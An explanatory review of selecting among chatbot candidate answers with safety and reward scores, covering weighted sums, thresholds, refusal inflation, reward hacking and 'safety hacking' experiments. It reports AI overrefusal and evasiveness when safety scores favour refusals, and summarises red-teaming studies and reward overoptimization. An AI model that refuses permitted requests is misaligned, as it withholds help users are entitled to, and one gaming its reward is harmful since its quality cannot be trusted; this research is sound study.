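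A second test compared LARA with other methods on 1,024 BeaverTails prompts, using a different pair of public models to score helpfulness and harm. For Llama, the calculated λ was 0.6. At that value, best-of-N had the best trade-off of the methods that leave the base model unchanged. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a relatively simple way of fine-tuning a model for safety, and about as harmless. Without a penalty, best-of-N produced very harmful answers. Raising λ to 2.0 made the answers less helpful and only marginally safer. Fine-tuning with Safe RLHF gave the best trade-off overall. The methods that steer each token were safer than the unsteered model but less helpful. For Qwen, the calculated λ was 2.0, and the comparison covered only 256 prompts.

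GPT-4o-mini then rated the same Llama answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. It ranked the methods in broadly the same order, with Safe RLHF first. But its ratings of best-of-N barely changed whether λ was 0, 0.6 or 2.0, so by this measure LARA's calibration made almost no difference.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* attributes the gap to the judge. Across all methods and values of λ, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, while the two scoring models' ratings correlated at 0.13. On this reading, GPT-4o-mini rates both qualities by how good an answer is overall, so its ratings cannot show when a method trades one for the other.

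The other possibility is that the gains are specific to the scorers. The reward and cost models that chose the answers were trained on BeaverTails, and the models that evaluated the answers come from the group that created BeaverTails. If the two pairs share mistakes, a higher λ could improve measured harmlessness without making the answers safer. In the same experiment, GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings did rise with λ for the three methods that steer each token. This supports the explanation because the judge could evidently detect some gains in safety, although those methods may have changed the text more. Human ratings of the answers chosen at each λ would help settle the question.

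A budget on average cost can also allow rare, severe failures. Suppose 99 answers have a cost of −4.5 and one has a cost of 10. The average is −4.36, which is within a budget of −4, but one user in a hundred gets a very harmful answer. When training models, Chittepu and colleagues use a stricter test that adds a margin for sampling error to the average. For these 100 answers, a 95% margin would raise the figure to about −4.11, which still passes. The margin protects against a sample that looks safe by luck, but the test still limits only the average cost.

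### Penalizing only the excess

Pandit and colleagues propose a rule that treats each answer separately and penalizes only the part of its cost above a limit d:

score = r(x, y) − λ · max(c(x, y) − d, 0)

Among candidates below the limit, cost has no effect and the most helpful one ranks highest. Because the penalty can't be negative, a very safe answer to one user can't offset a dangerous answer to another, as it could if the limit applied to the average cost across answers.

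In the wasp pool, again take cost as 1 minus the safety score, and set the limit at 0.20. A exceeds the limit by 0.40 and B by 0.05, while C, D and E are within it. This rule selects A when λ is below 0.29, B when λ is between 0.29 and 3, and C at every higher value. In a weighted sum, a large enough λ always selects a refusal, but in this rule it selects the most relevant candidate within the limit, as a threshold of 0.80 does. If every candidate exceeds the limit, a threshold returns nothing, while this rule still returns an answer. When λ is large, that answer is only slightly more harmful than the least harmful candidate.

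The rule guarantees that if at least one candidate is within the limit and λ is at least R/ε, where R is the highest possible reward, the cost of the selected answer exceeds the limit by at most ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, a λ of 20 keeps the excess to at most 0.05. The proof assumes that the candidate within the limit has a reward of at least zero. Many reward models give negative scores, and if rewards range from −R to R, λ has to be twice as large. The guarantee also applies only to the cost model's score, so it doesn't protect against dangerous answers that the cost model rates as safe.

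To test the rule, Pandit and colleagues generated ten answers to each of 80 prompts with each of two fine-tuned models, their own and one trained with Safe RLHF. They used the formula above to select the best answer from each set of ten. A human expert judged 76 of the 80 answers selected from their model to be safe, and 73 to be both safe and helpful. The corresponding counts for the Safe RLHF model were 49 and 44.

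This experiment compared two models rather than two selection rules, so it cannot show that penalizing only the excess works better than a weighted sum. It also did not include single answers to the same prompts. The closest comparison is a separate experiment in which human evaluators judged one answer per prompt from each type of model.

| Model | One answer: safe | One answer: safe and helpful | Best of 10: safe | Best of 10: safe and helpful |
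|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 64.0% | 59.2% | 61% | 55% |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | 93.6% | 90.3% | 95% | 91% |

Choosing from ten answers made no visible difference to either model. Most of the safety in these results seems to come from fine-tuning, although the two experiments used different random samples of prompts, and 80 prompts are too few to detect a small gain.

### Which rule suits which aim

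A developer cleaning training texts usually cares more about the average than about any single text. A weighted sum fits that aim, and the developer can set the weight with a LARA-style calibration instead of guessing. The weighted sum also requires the least from the safety scorer, which only has to rank texts correctly and space its scores sensibly.

A safety threshold is the better choice for a public chatbot, because one dangerous answer can injure someone even if the others are harmless. This assumes that the developer has checked what the scores mean on the chatbot's own answers and that the chatbot may abstain. If a system must always return an answer, a steep penalty for risk above a limit has nearly the same effect.

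Multiplying the relevance and safety scores suits cases where an answer is worthless unless it is both relevant and safe, and where both scores behave like probabilities. A conditional rule, which ranks answers differently when the prompt is risky, makes sense only if the system can reliably recognize risky prompts.

Developers can also combine a threshold with a weighting. For the wasp question, a threshold of 0.50 would remove the advice to seal the hole, and weighting the remaining scores equally would return the full instructions with precautions. Any threshold from just above 0.40 up to 0.75 gives the same result, as does any safety weight below 0.625.

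## How a safety score changes which answer wins

In the wasp-nest pool, every safer answer was also less relevant. If that pattern holds across many pools, choosing the safest candidate will make answers less relevant on average. A simple statistical model shows how much relevance is lost and when a reranker can avoid the loss.

### A model of the trade-off

Suppose the relevance and safety scores of a base model's answers to one prompt each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let ρ be the correlation between the two scores. It is 1 if safer answers are always more relevant, 0 if the scores are unrelated, and −1 if safer answers are always less relevant. When ρ is −0.3, the safer of two randomly chosen answers is the less relevant one about 60% of the time.

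In this model, one part of a candidate's relevance depends on its safety and another part, ε, does not:

relevance = ρ · safety + √(1 − ρ²) · ε

Picking the safest of N candidates raises the average safety score to the expected maximum of N standard normal values, which is 1.03 when N is 4 and 1.77 when N is 16. The average of ε stays at 0 because ε is independent of safety, so the average relevance of the chosen answer is ρ times the expected maximum. With a ρ of −0.3 and 16 candidates, the chosen answer is on average 0.53 standard deviations less relevant than a single unselected one.

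A weighted sum avoids this loss over most of its range. The table gives the average scores of the chosen answer for the same ρ and N.

| Weight on safety | Relevance | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | −0.53 |
| 0.25 | 1.67 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| 1 | −0.53 | 1.77 |

With equal weights, the chosen answer scores about 1.04 standard deviations above one returned without reranking on both relevance and safety. Ranking by relevance alone would return an answer about 0.7 standard deviations more relevant than the chosen one. The chosen answer becomes less relevant than one returned without reranking only when the weight on safety exceeds 1/(1 − ρ), which is 0.77 here.

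Raising the safety weight also sacrifices the least relevance in the first quarter of its range. Going from 0 to 0.25 lowers relevance by 0.10 and raises safety by 0.59, while going from 0.75 to 1 lowers relevance by 0.59 and raises safety by only 0.10. A larger pool of candidates increases all these figures by the same proportion, but slowly. With 64 candidates, the expected maximum is 2.34, only a third higher than with 16.

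### Why the correlation depends on the prompt

ρ varies with the question a chatbot is asked. When someone asks for a nerve agent recipe, the candidate that complies best is the most dangerous, so ρ is close to −1 if relevance means doing what the user asked. When someone asks how long to boil an egg, nearly every candidate is harmless and ρ may be near 0. When someone asks about the dose of a medicine, ρ can be positive, because an answer that gets the dose wrong is both less useful and less safe than one that gets it right.

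The next table shows what this does to the choice among 16 candidates.

| ρ | Relevance of the safest candidate | Both scores, with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 1.42 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| −0.3 | −0.53 | 1.04 |
| −0.8 | −1.41 | 0.56 |

Because the model rescales the scores for each prompt, they don't show how much the answers differ in safety. The safest of 16 answers about eggs is 1.77 standard deviations safer than average, even if all 16 are almost equally safe. In that case, choosing by safety gains almost nothing and gives up the chance to pick a better answer.

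*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence from real answers. For its two sets of comparisons, which are in Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies to ordinary requests and the more harmful of two replies to hostile ones. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. This result bears directly on how a reranker would order a pool of answers, because each comparison is between two replies in the same conversation.

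On the hostile prompts, as one would expect, the helpfulness scorer usually gave the higher score to the reply that people found more harmful. More surprisingly, on ordinary requests the harmlessness scorer usually gave the higher score to the less helpful reply, although few of the replies to those requests can have been dangerous. It had probably learned to score cautious replies higher whether or not caution was needed. So the two scores can conflict even where relevance and safety don't. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained on both sets of data could learn to score both qualities, and that larger models did so more reliably.

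The correlation also depends on what counts as relevant. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had people label 1,250 answers from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 for relevance and harm. A refusal got the top relevance mark if it gave a reason that referred to the prompt and offered a safe alternative, while "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request" got the lowest. By this standard, 91% of the harmless answers were fully relevant, as were 84% of the harmful ones. The correlation between harm and relevance was only −0.07, so safer answers were, if anything, slightly more relevant. However, each prompt had only one answer, so these figures compare answers to different prompts and can't be used to estimate ρ for the candidates in one pool.

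Some of the conflict arose on harmless prompts. Of the 40 answers that were more harmful than their prompts, 32 followed prompts in which the annotators had found no harm. One prompt stated that the thumbscrew was an early modern torture instrument. The answer described how it crushed the fingers, and received the top mark for relevance and a medium one for violence. A reranker that weighted safety heavily would favour a vaguer account, which would probably not be better for someone studying history. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some answers of this kind in a further test, on public prompts, were faithful historical or educational answers.

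A pool can contain candidates that are both safe and helpful even if safety and helpfulness are negatively correlated across models. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compared many ways of training agents, which are models that act through software tools. Safety and helpfulness had a correlation of about −0.88 across those training methods, and training for both at once only moved the agents to another point on the same line. Yet some models in the training data scored highly on both. A simple strategy was usually enough, such as gathering information and then offering the user clear options without acting.

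### How refusals win

The normal model leaves out refusals, which form a separate group with very high safety scores and very low relevance. Suppose a base model refuses a given prompt with probability q each time, and every refusal scores safer than every other answer. Ranking by safety alone then returns a refusal whenever the pool of N answers contains one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, the same formula as for finding an acceptable candidate.

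| Refusals among single answers | 4 candidates | 16 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 19% | 56% | 96% |
| 20% | 59% | 97% | over 99.9% |

With 16 candidates, a model that refuses one time in twenty thus becomes a system that refuses more often than it answers. As before, the formula holds for a single prompt, not for an average over many. Selection changes nothing on prompts that the model always refuses or always answers, so refusals increase mainly on borderline prompts, where many refusals are likely to be unnecessary.

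Including relevance in the score can reverse the effect of pool size, so that a larger pool makes refusals rarer. Suppose each candidate has a 5% chance of being a refusal and a 30% chance of being an answer with a higher combined score than a refusal. The system returns a refusal only if the pool contains one and nothing that beats it. That happens 6% of the time with four candidates and 0.2% with 16. But if the safety weight is so high that only 1% of candidates beat a refusal, the system returns a refusal 48% of the time with 16 candidates.

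Bai and colleagues explain why a scorer might rate refusals so highly. Their crowdworkers chose the more harmful of two replies, so the reward model learned what to avoid but not what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. A reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score. Earlier in the project, assistants trained against such a scorer gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem.

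Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to explain why a request is harmful and try to talk the person out of it, as a hostage negotiator would. To teach a scorer to value such replies, they proposed asking crowdworkers to choose the best possible reply instead of the worst.

### The red-teaming experiment of 2022

An early test of reranking for harmlessness used the same family of models. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers to make an AI assistant say harmful things, a practice known as red teaming. They collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. The workers did not know which of these versions they were attacking:

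- a plain language model with one sample conversation in its prompt;
- a prompted model, with 14 sample conversations that showed a helpful, honest and harmless assistant;
- a reranked model, which drew 16 replies from the prompted model, scored them for harmlessness and kept the two least harmful;
- a model trained by reinforcement learning to get high scores from the same scorer.

At each turn the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, which made the test somewhat harder for the reranked model than ordinary best-of-16 would have been. Under the normal distribution assumed above, the second-safest of 16 candidates scores on average 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and the safest scores 1.77 above it.

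After each conversation, the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. By these ratings, the reranked model was the hardest to attack at every size, while the 14 sample conversations made no discernible difference. The largest model trained by reinforcement learning did as well as the reranked one on the scorer's harmlessness score. That score is biased toward both models, because the reranked model's answers were selected for high scores and the other model was trained to get them. The workers' ratings are more independent but noisy. Reviewers who reread 1,000 conversations with the other versions showed only poor to fair agreement on whether an attack had succeeded.

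Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the reranked model may have been so hard to attack because it tended to be evasive. They formed this impression by reading the replies, not by counting refusals, but it fits the arithmetic above. Although the scorer had also learned from comparisons of helpfulness, what it had learned about harm probably affected its scores more in hostile conversations.

Reranking did not make the assistant fully safe either. In one conversation, the reranked model answered a harmful question, and its replies became reluctant only as the requests got worse. The models date from 2022 and were much weaker than current ones, so the experiment is better evidence of how reranking works than of how often a modern chatbot would refuse.

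### Rewarding safe partial answers

Later work has tried to change which harmless answer scores best. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, traces the earlier assistant's evasiveness to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive answers. After one objectionable question, that assistant could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. The project aimed for an assistant that still declines unethical requests but always engages and explains its refusals.

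OpenAI built a similar aim into the reward for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe training in which one model scores an answer's safety, s, and another its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h · s

Multiplying the scores is also one of the rules for reranking. The new part is the definition of helpfulness, which counts indirect help as well as direct help. An answer can get a high h by doing what the user asked or by giving a well-reasoned refusal with useful, safe alternatives. Suppose a dangerous request produces a full answer with h = 0.95 and s = 0, a bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a partial answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the partial answer ranks first, whereas a safety score alone would tie it with the bare refusal.

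In one example of a dual-use request, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, a user asked for the exact electrical specifications needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3, trained to either comply or refuse, gave full details. When the same information was requested in slightly more suspicious wording, o3 refused outright. GPT-5 declined to give the figures but referred the user to fireworks standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

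Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in training method, one with refusals and one with safe completions. An AI grader judged their answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with useful alternatives a higher one.

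People who had not seen OpenAI's safety policy also compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied. OpenAI ran these tests itself, but the human ratings make it unlikely that the helpfulness gain comes only from the grader's scale.

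This suggests that a developer could try a relevance scorer that gives credit for safe alternatives, and a base model that writes them often enough for the pool to contain one, though none of this tests reranking.

More recent training methods treat harmful and harmless prompts separately. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewards a model for recognizing harmful intent early in its reasoning on harmful prompts, and uses a different reward model to discourage refusals on harmless ones. *SAVeR²* (2026) adds harmless prompts that look harmful, and rewards the model for reasoning that the request is harmless and then answering it.

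Other methods work without retraining. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests it answers or refuses. *RISA* (2026) inspects the first response and corrects refusals after the base model has written them, which is closer to what a reranker could do.

### How far selection moves the output

Researchers often measure how much a method changes a language model's output by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each text the system returns, take the probability that the system returns it, divide by the probability that the base model writes it, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the texts the system returns. It is zero if selection changes nothing, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-N:

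KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

The bound is 0.64 nats for 4 candidates, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64. It comes from the case where every text has a different score and a very low probability. If a text scores higher than a share u of the base model's output, selecting the best of N candidates multiplies its probability by N · u^(N−1). With 16 candidates, the best texts become 16 times as probable and those with the median score become 2,048 times less probable. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected texts gives the bound.

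Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula, which many earlier papers treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound and that the true value can be far lower. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, and the scorer prefers one. As N grows, the system returns the preferred output almost every time. The formula grows without limit, but the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats.

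If the two outputs are "refuse" and "answer", the example shows how a small divergence can accompany a large change in behaviour. A model that refuses half the time would refuse almost always, with a divergence of no more than 0.69 nats. With 16 candidates, the model that refuses 5% of the time would refuse 56% of the time if the safety scorer gave all refusals the same score and all other answers a single lower score, and the system broke ties at random. The divergence would be 1.01 nats, well below the bound of 1.84.

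Averaging over prompts can hide the change further. If only one prompt in ten allows both refusals and answers, and selection changes nothing on the others, the average divergence is 0.10 nats. Beirami and colleagues note that a small divergence is desirable because it implies the base model's capabilities are largely preserved. That can be true here as well, since the base model could still answer these questions even though users see its answers less often.

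If a system instead keeps sampling until a candidate passes a safety threshold, the divergence from the base model is log(1/a), where a is the share of the base model's answers that would pass. The divergence is 0.69 nats if half the answers pass, but only 0.05 if 95% pass. If only refusals pass and they make up 5% of the answers, the divergence is 3.0 nats and the user always gets a refusal.

The win rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer beats an ordinary sample, can be just as uninformative. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-N has a win rate of at most N/(N + 1), or 94% with 16 candidates. Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is a more natural goal than average reward, but a system that mostly refuses can still have a high win rate on safety. To find out whether a safety score has made a chatbot evasive, a developer has to count its refusals, including refusals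 of harmless prompts that look risky.

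## Why more candidates can make the chosen answer less safe

A safety score that favours refusals makes a chatbot evasive. Reranking can also select a harmful answer that the scorers have scored too highly. With some scorers, this happens more often when there are more candidates.

### How selection finds a scorer's mistakes

An answer can rank first in the pool because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose the score is the answer's true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 candidates then has an average score of 2.50, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. With 64 candidates, the average rises to 3.31, and half of it is still error. Adding candidates therefore widens the gap between the chosen answer's score and its quality, but the quality still improves on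 average.

Adding candidates can lower quality when most of the highest-scoring answers are overrated. In a simulation by Schweisthal and colleagues, the base model gives one of 16 decent answers, with a quality between 0.55 and 0.85, in 96% of draws. In the other 4%, it gives one of eight bad answers, with a quality between 0.05 and 0.25, and the scorer overrates each of these by 0.65. Only two of the bad answers outscore every decent one, and together they make up 1% of draws. With eight candidates, selection raised average quality from about 0.68 to 0.75. With 256, selection lowered it to 0.29, because a pool that large usually contains one of those two answers.

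Researchers call this decline overoptimization or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it early on in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) and found that pursuing an imperfect reward too hard can eventually lower the true reward. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues studied the problem for methods that leave the base model unchanged and proposed tuning N to limit it.

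Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analysed it mathematically in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* They assumed that the reward model's squared error is small on the base model's typical answers, and showed that best-of-N can still fall short of the best achievable average reward. They proposed a more complicated method that holds the output closer to the base model. According to Sriraman and Block, however, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better in practice, either in quality or in the number of samples it needed. (Block worked on both papers.)

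The damage a large pool does depends on the reward model. Schweisthal and colleagues generated 512 answers to each question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so they could check whether the chosen answers were correct. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the pool grew from one candidate to 256.

| Base model | OASST reward model | Skywork reward model |
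|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

With OASST, the average score of the chosen answer kept rising as the pool of candidates grew, but accuracy peaked and then fell. A developer who tracked only the score would not have noticed the drop in accuracy.

### Unsafe answers that pass the filter

Wachi and colleagues show that a safety threshold may not contain the problem, even though it limits the reward model to answers that the safety scorer has passed. They define safety hacking as returning an unsafe answer that passes the safety scorer, and they distinguish two causes. The filter lets some unsafe answers through (contamination), and the reward model may then rank those answers above the safe ones (amplification).

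The clearest case is one where some unsafe answers pass the filter and have a higher reward than any safe answer. If p is the probability that a single draw is such an answer, then:

P(the system returns an unsafe answer) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^N

The same formula gives the probability of finding at least one acceptable candidate, but here a higher probability is worse for the user. If p is 1%, the probability here is at least 0.15 with 16 candidates, 0.63 with 100 and 0.99 with 500.

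More candidates can make the chosen answer less safe even if some safe answers score as high as the unsafe ones. Suppose 1% of generated answers are unsafe but pass the filter with a reward above some high level, and 0.1% are safe and also pass with a reward above that level. In a pool of 100, there is a 90% chance that no safe candidate exceeds the level, and a 33% chance that no candidate of either kind does. Subtracting gives a 57% chance that only unsafe candidates exceed it, in which case an unsafe one is chosen.

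As the pool grows, the winning reward moves into the upper tail of the distribution, which few answers reach, so the outcome depends on whether safe or unsafe answers are more common there. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 if, as the pool grows, there is always a reward level that at least one unsafe candidate almost surely exceeds and that almost surely no safe candidate does. This happens, for example, when the reward model's errors follow a bell curve for both kinds of answer but are more widely spread for the unsafe ones. Safety hacking then becomes certain in the limit however rarely unsafe answers pass the filter, although a lower pass rate means that the pool has to be larger before an unsafe answer is likely to win.

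Reranking can make answers less safe even when the filter and the reward model are accurate on average. Suppose a base model gives a safe answer 99.9% of the time and an unsafe one 0.1% of the time, the filter passes both, and the reward model rates the unsafe answer slightly higher. The filter and the reward model each have a tiny average error, but with 3,000 candidates, the reranker returns the unsafe answer 95% of the time. With 16 candidates, it returns the unsafe answer only 1.6% of the time, but that is still about 16 times the base model's rate.

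In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, a large pool of candidates was harmful only when combined with a misleading reward. Of the simulated answers, 39% were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the other 60%. The safe answers had a true quality of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 on safe answers and 1.0 on unsafe ones. The unsafe share of returned answers rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. When the standard deviation was 0.2 for both, the unsafe share fell to zero by the time the pool reached 32 candidates. Choosing at random among the candidates that passed kept the unsafe share near its starting level.

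### The experiment with 714 adversarial prompts

To test this on real text, Wachi and colleagues took prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from three collections, JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench. They used 714 prompts for testing and 179 for setting parameters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, wrote 256 answers to each prompt. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers with a safety threshold of 0.95, and a reward model chose among those that passed. The main reward model was Beaver, which Dai and colleagues trained for *Safe RLHF*. HarmBench's classifier then judged whether the chosen answer was safe.

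With the Beaver reward model, the unsafe share of returned answers rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256, while with a newer Skywork reward model it fell from 9.1% to 6.8%. Both tests used the same candidates, filter decisions and safety labels, so the difference comes entirely from how the reward models ranked the answers.

An unsafe answer can be returned either because no safe candidate passed the filter or because an unsafe candidate had a higher reward than the safe ones that passed. The last two columns give the share of returned answers that were unsafe for each reason in pools of 256 candidates. The last row is from a repeat of the Beaver test with Google's ShieldGemma as the filter.

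| Filter and reward model | Unsafe, N = 1 | Unsafe, N = 256 | No safe candidate passed | Unsafe outranked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

(The parts don't always add up exactly because of rounding.)

With one candidate, an unsafe answer gets through only when no safe candidate was available. A larger pool nearly eliminates these cases because coverage rises with N, but it also creates mixed pools, where the reward model must choose between safe and unsafe candidates. In the ShieldGemma test, it chose an unsafe candidate from 35% of the mixed pools. Under Llama Guard 3, Skywork chose less than half as many unsafe answers from mixed pools as Beaver did, so its total number of unsafe answers fell.

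A plausible reason is that Beaver was trained only on judgements of helpfulness, so on dangerous prompts it may score the more harmful answer higher. When the relevance scorer does not account for harm, nothing after the filter corrects the filter's mistakes. A reward model that also gives harmful answers lower scores counts safety twice, which may be an advantage in this design.

Wachi and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini rate the answers on a scale that gives 1 to a safe answer that fully meets a legitimate request, and 0 to one that is unsafe or useless. As the pool of candidates grew, Beaver's scores for the chosen answers rose, but GPT-5-mini's ratings fell. This suggests that the larger pool was not making answers more useful in exchange for some safety.

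All the prompts were adversarial, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would receive an unsafe answer. The safety labels also came from HarmBench's classifier. If it wrongly flags the kind of answer that Beaver ranks highly, such as a long and detailed one, some of the measured increase is false alarms. The increase of 2.7 percentage points with ShieldGemma is uncertain too, because the two rates had standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points.

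The percentages also exclude abstentions, which probably understates the effect of a larger pool. With ShieldGemma, the system abstained on 14.2% of prompts with one candidate and 1.3% with 256. As a share of all prompts, unsafe answers therefore rose from roughly 10% to 15%, a larger increase than the table shows. With the larger pool, the system answered some prompts it had previously abstained on, and some of those answers were unsafe.

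The experiment also does not confirm the claim about the limit, since results from 256 candidates do not show what would happen with a million. Skywork's favourable trend could in principle reverse in larger pools.

### Limiting how far selection can concentrate

If the trouble comes from always taking the highest reward, one remedy is to take it less often. Wachi and colleagues adapt the approach of Huang and colleagues into a method they call constrained pessimistic sampling. It discards candidates below the safety threshold, caps extreme rewards, and then chooses among the rest at random, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

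weight of candidate i = max(0, (rᵢ − λ) / β)

Here rᵢ is the capped reward, β sets how cautious the method is, and λ is the number that makes the weights average 1. Suppose three candidates pass, with rewards of 1, 2 and 4. With β at 1, the method returns them with probabilities of 0%, 17% and 83%. With β at 4, the probabilities are 22%, 31% and 47%. The method becomes ordinary best-of-N when β is very small and a random choice when β is very large.

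The method comes with a guarantee that doesn't depend on N. If κ is the unsafe share of the answers that pass the filter, and R is the range of the capped rewards, the probability of returning an unsafe answer is at most:

κ + √(R · κ(1 − κ) / β)

The actual share of returned answers that are unsafe can be well below this limit. In the simulation with 8,192 candidates, κ was 2.5% and R/β was 4, so the limit was 34%. The actual share was about 1.5%, compared with almost 100% for plain selection. Lowering β from 1 to 0.02 raised the actual share to 15%.

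The method worked less well on the real prompts. With Beaver, its unsafe share stayed closer to that of a random choice among the passing candidates, as intended. But with Skywork and 256 candidates, 8.7% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 6.8% for plain selection. Skywork tended to rank safe answers higher, so choosing its top-ranked answers less often gave up some of that protection. Concentrating less on high rewards limits the harm from a bad reward model, but it also loses some of the benefit of a good one. The method also cannot remove unsafe answers that have already passed the filter.

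Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule. The system draws N candidates, keeps the fraction 1/k with the highest rewards, and returns one of those at random. With k at 16, drawing 16 candidates gives ordinary best-of-16, while drawing 160 returns one of the top ten. The rule never makes an answer more than k times as probable as it was under the base model, however many candidates are drawn. If 1% of draws are unsafe answers that outscore every safe one, picking the highest-reward answer from 500 candidates returns an unsafe one 99% of the time. With k at 16, the new rule does so at most 16% of the time.

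That is almost the same as the 15% risk of best-of-16. The rule therefore prevents a large pool from causing extra harm, but a developer could get much the same protection with far less computation by generating only 16 candidates. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the dominant method except where a larger N must never hurt. Their paper is purely theoretical and includes no safety filter, so the rule's performance in a filtered system is unknown.

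Sriraman and Block also dispute the conclusion that best-of-N is suboptimal. They measure success by win rate, rather than by average true reward as Huang and colleagues did, and assume that the reward model seldom misranks a pair of typical answers. They prove that best-of-N with the right N is as good as any method can be, apart from a logarithmic factor. Their bound on the shortfall has one part that shrinks as a larger pool reaches better answers and another that grows roughly in proportion to N times the rate of misranked pairs, so the right N balances the two.

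This is a reasonable defence of the simpler method for general answer quality, but a weaker one for safety, because a win rate counts a dangerous answer as one lost comparison, the same as a dull answer. According to both papers, too large an N does harm.

### Raising the threshold as candidates accumulate

A fixed threshold becomes easier to pass by luck as the system draws more candidates. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, raise it to compensate. Their method begins with a different kind of reward model. Annotators who compare answers may also reject all of them, and the model learns the probability of each choice:

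P(annotator chooses answer i) = e^(rᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ e^(rⱼ))

The 1 in the denominator represents the option of rejecting every answer. It sets a zero point, which ordinary reward models lack, so people would probably accept an answer with a positive reward and reject one with a negative reward.

The system then generates candidates in small batches. After each batch it compares the best reward so far with a threshold, and stops if the reward is higher. If no candidate has passed after the last batch, it can abstain. To set the thresholds, Rho and Lee collect rewards from hard prompts, those for which the base model very rarely writes an acceptable answer. If F(t) is the share of these rewards at or below t, the threshold for N candidates is the value τ that satisfies:

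F(τ)^N = F(0)

Suppose 5% of answers to hard prompts get a positive reward, nearly all of them by mistake. With a threshold of zero, the chance that at least one of 16 candidates passes is 56%. The formula raises the threshold until each answer has only a 0.32% chance of passing, which brings the chance that at least one of the 16 passes back to 5%. In Rho and Lee's experiment, the threshold rose from 0.26 for four candidates to 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

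The experiment tested the method on a very small model that continued film reviews, and counted a continuation as acceptable if its sentiment was positive. With best-of-N, the number of unacceptable answers that the reward model accepted rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32. Two batches of 16 with rising thresholds reduced the number to 63, but the share of acceptable answers that the system accepted, out of those it had found, fell from 95.4% to 65.7%. The published counts add up to 2,000 cases, although the paper gives 1,000 test prompts. A sentiment classifier with random noise stood in for the annotators, and the experiment didn't involve safety.

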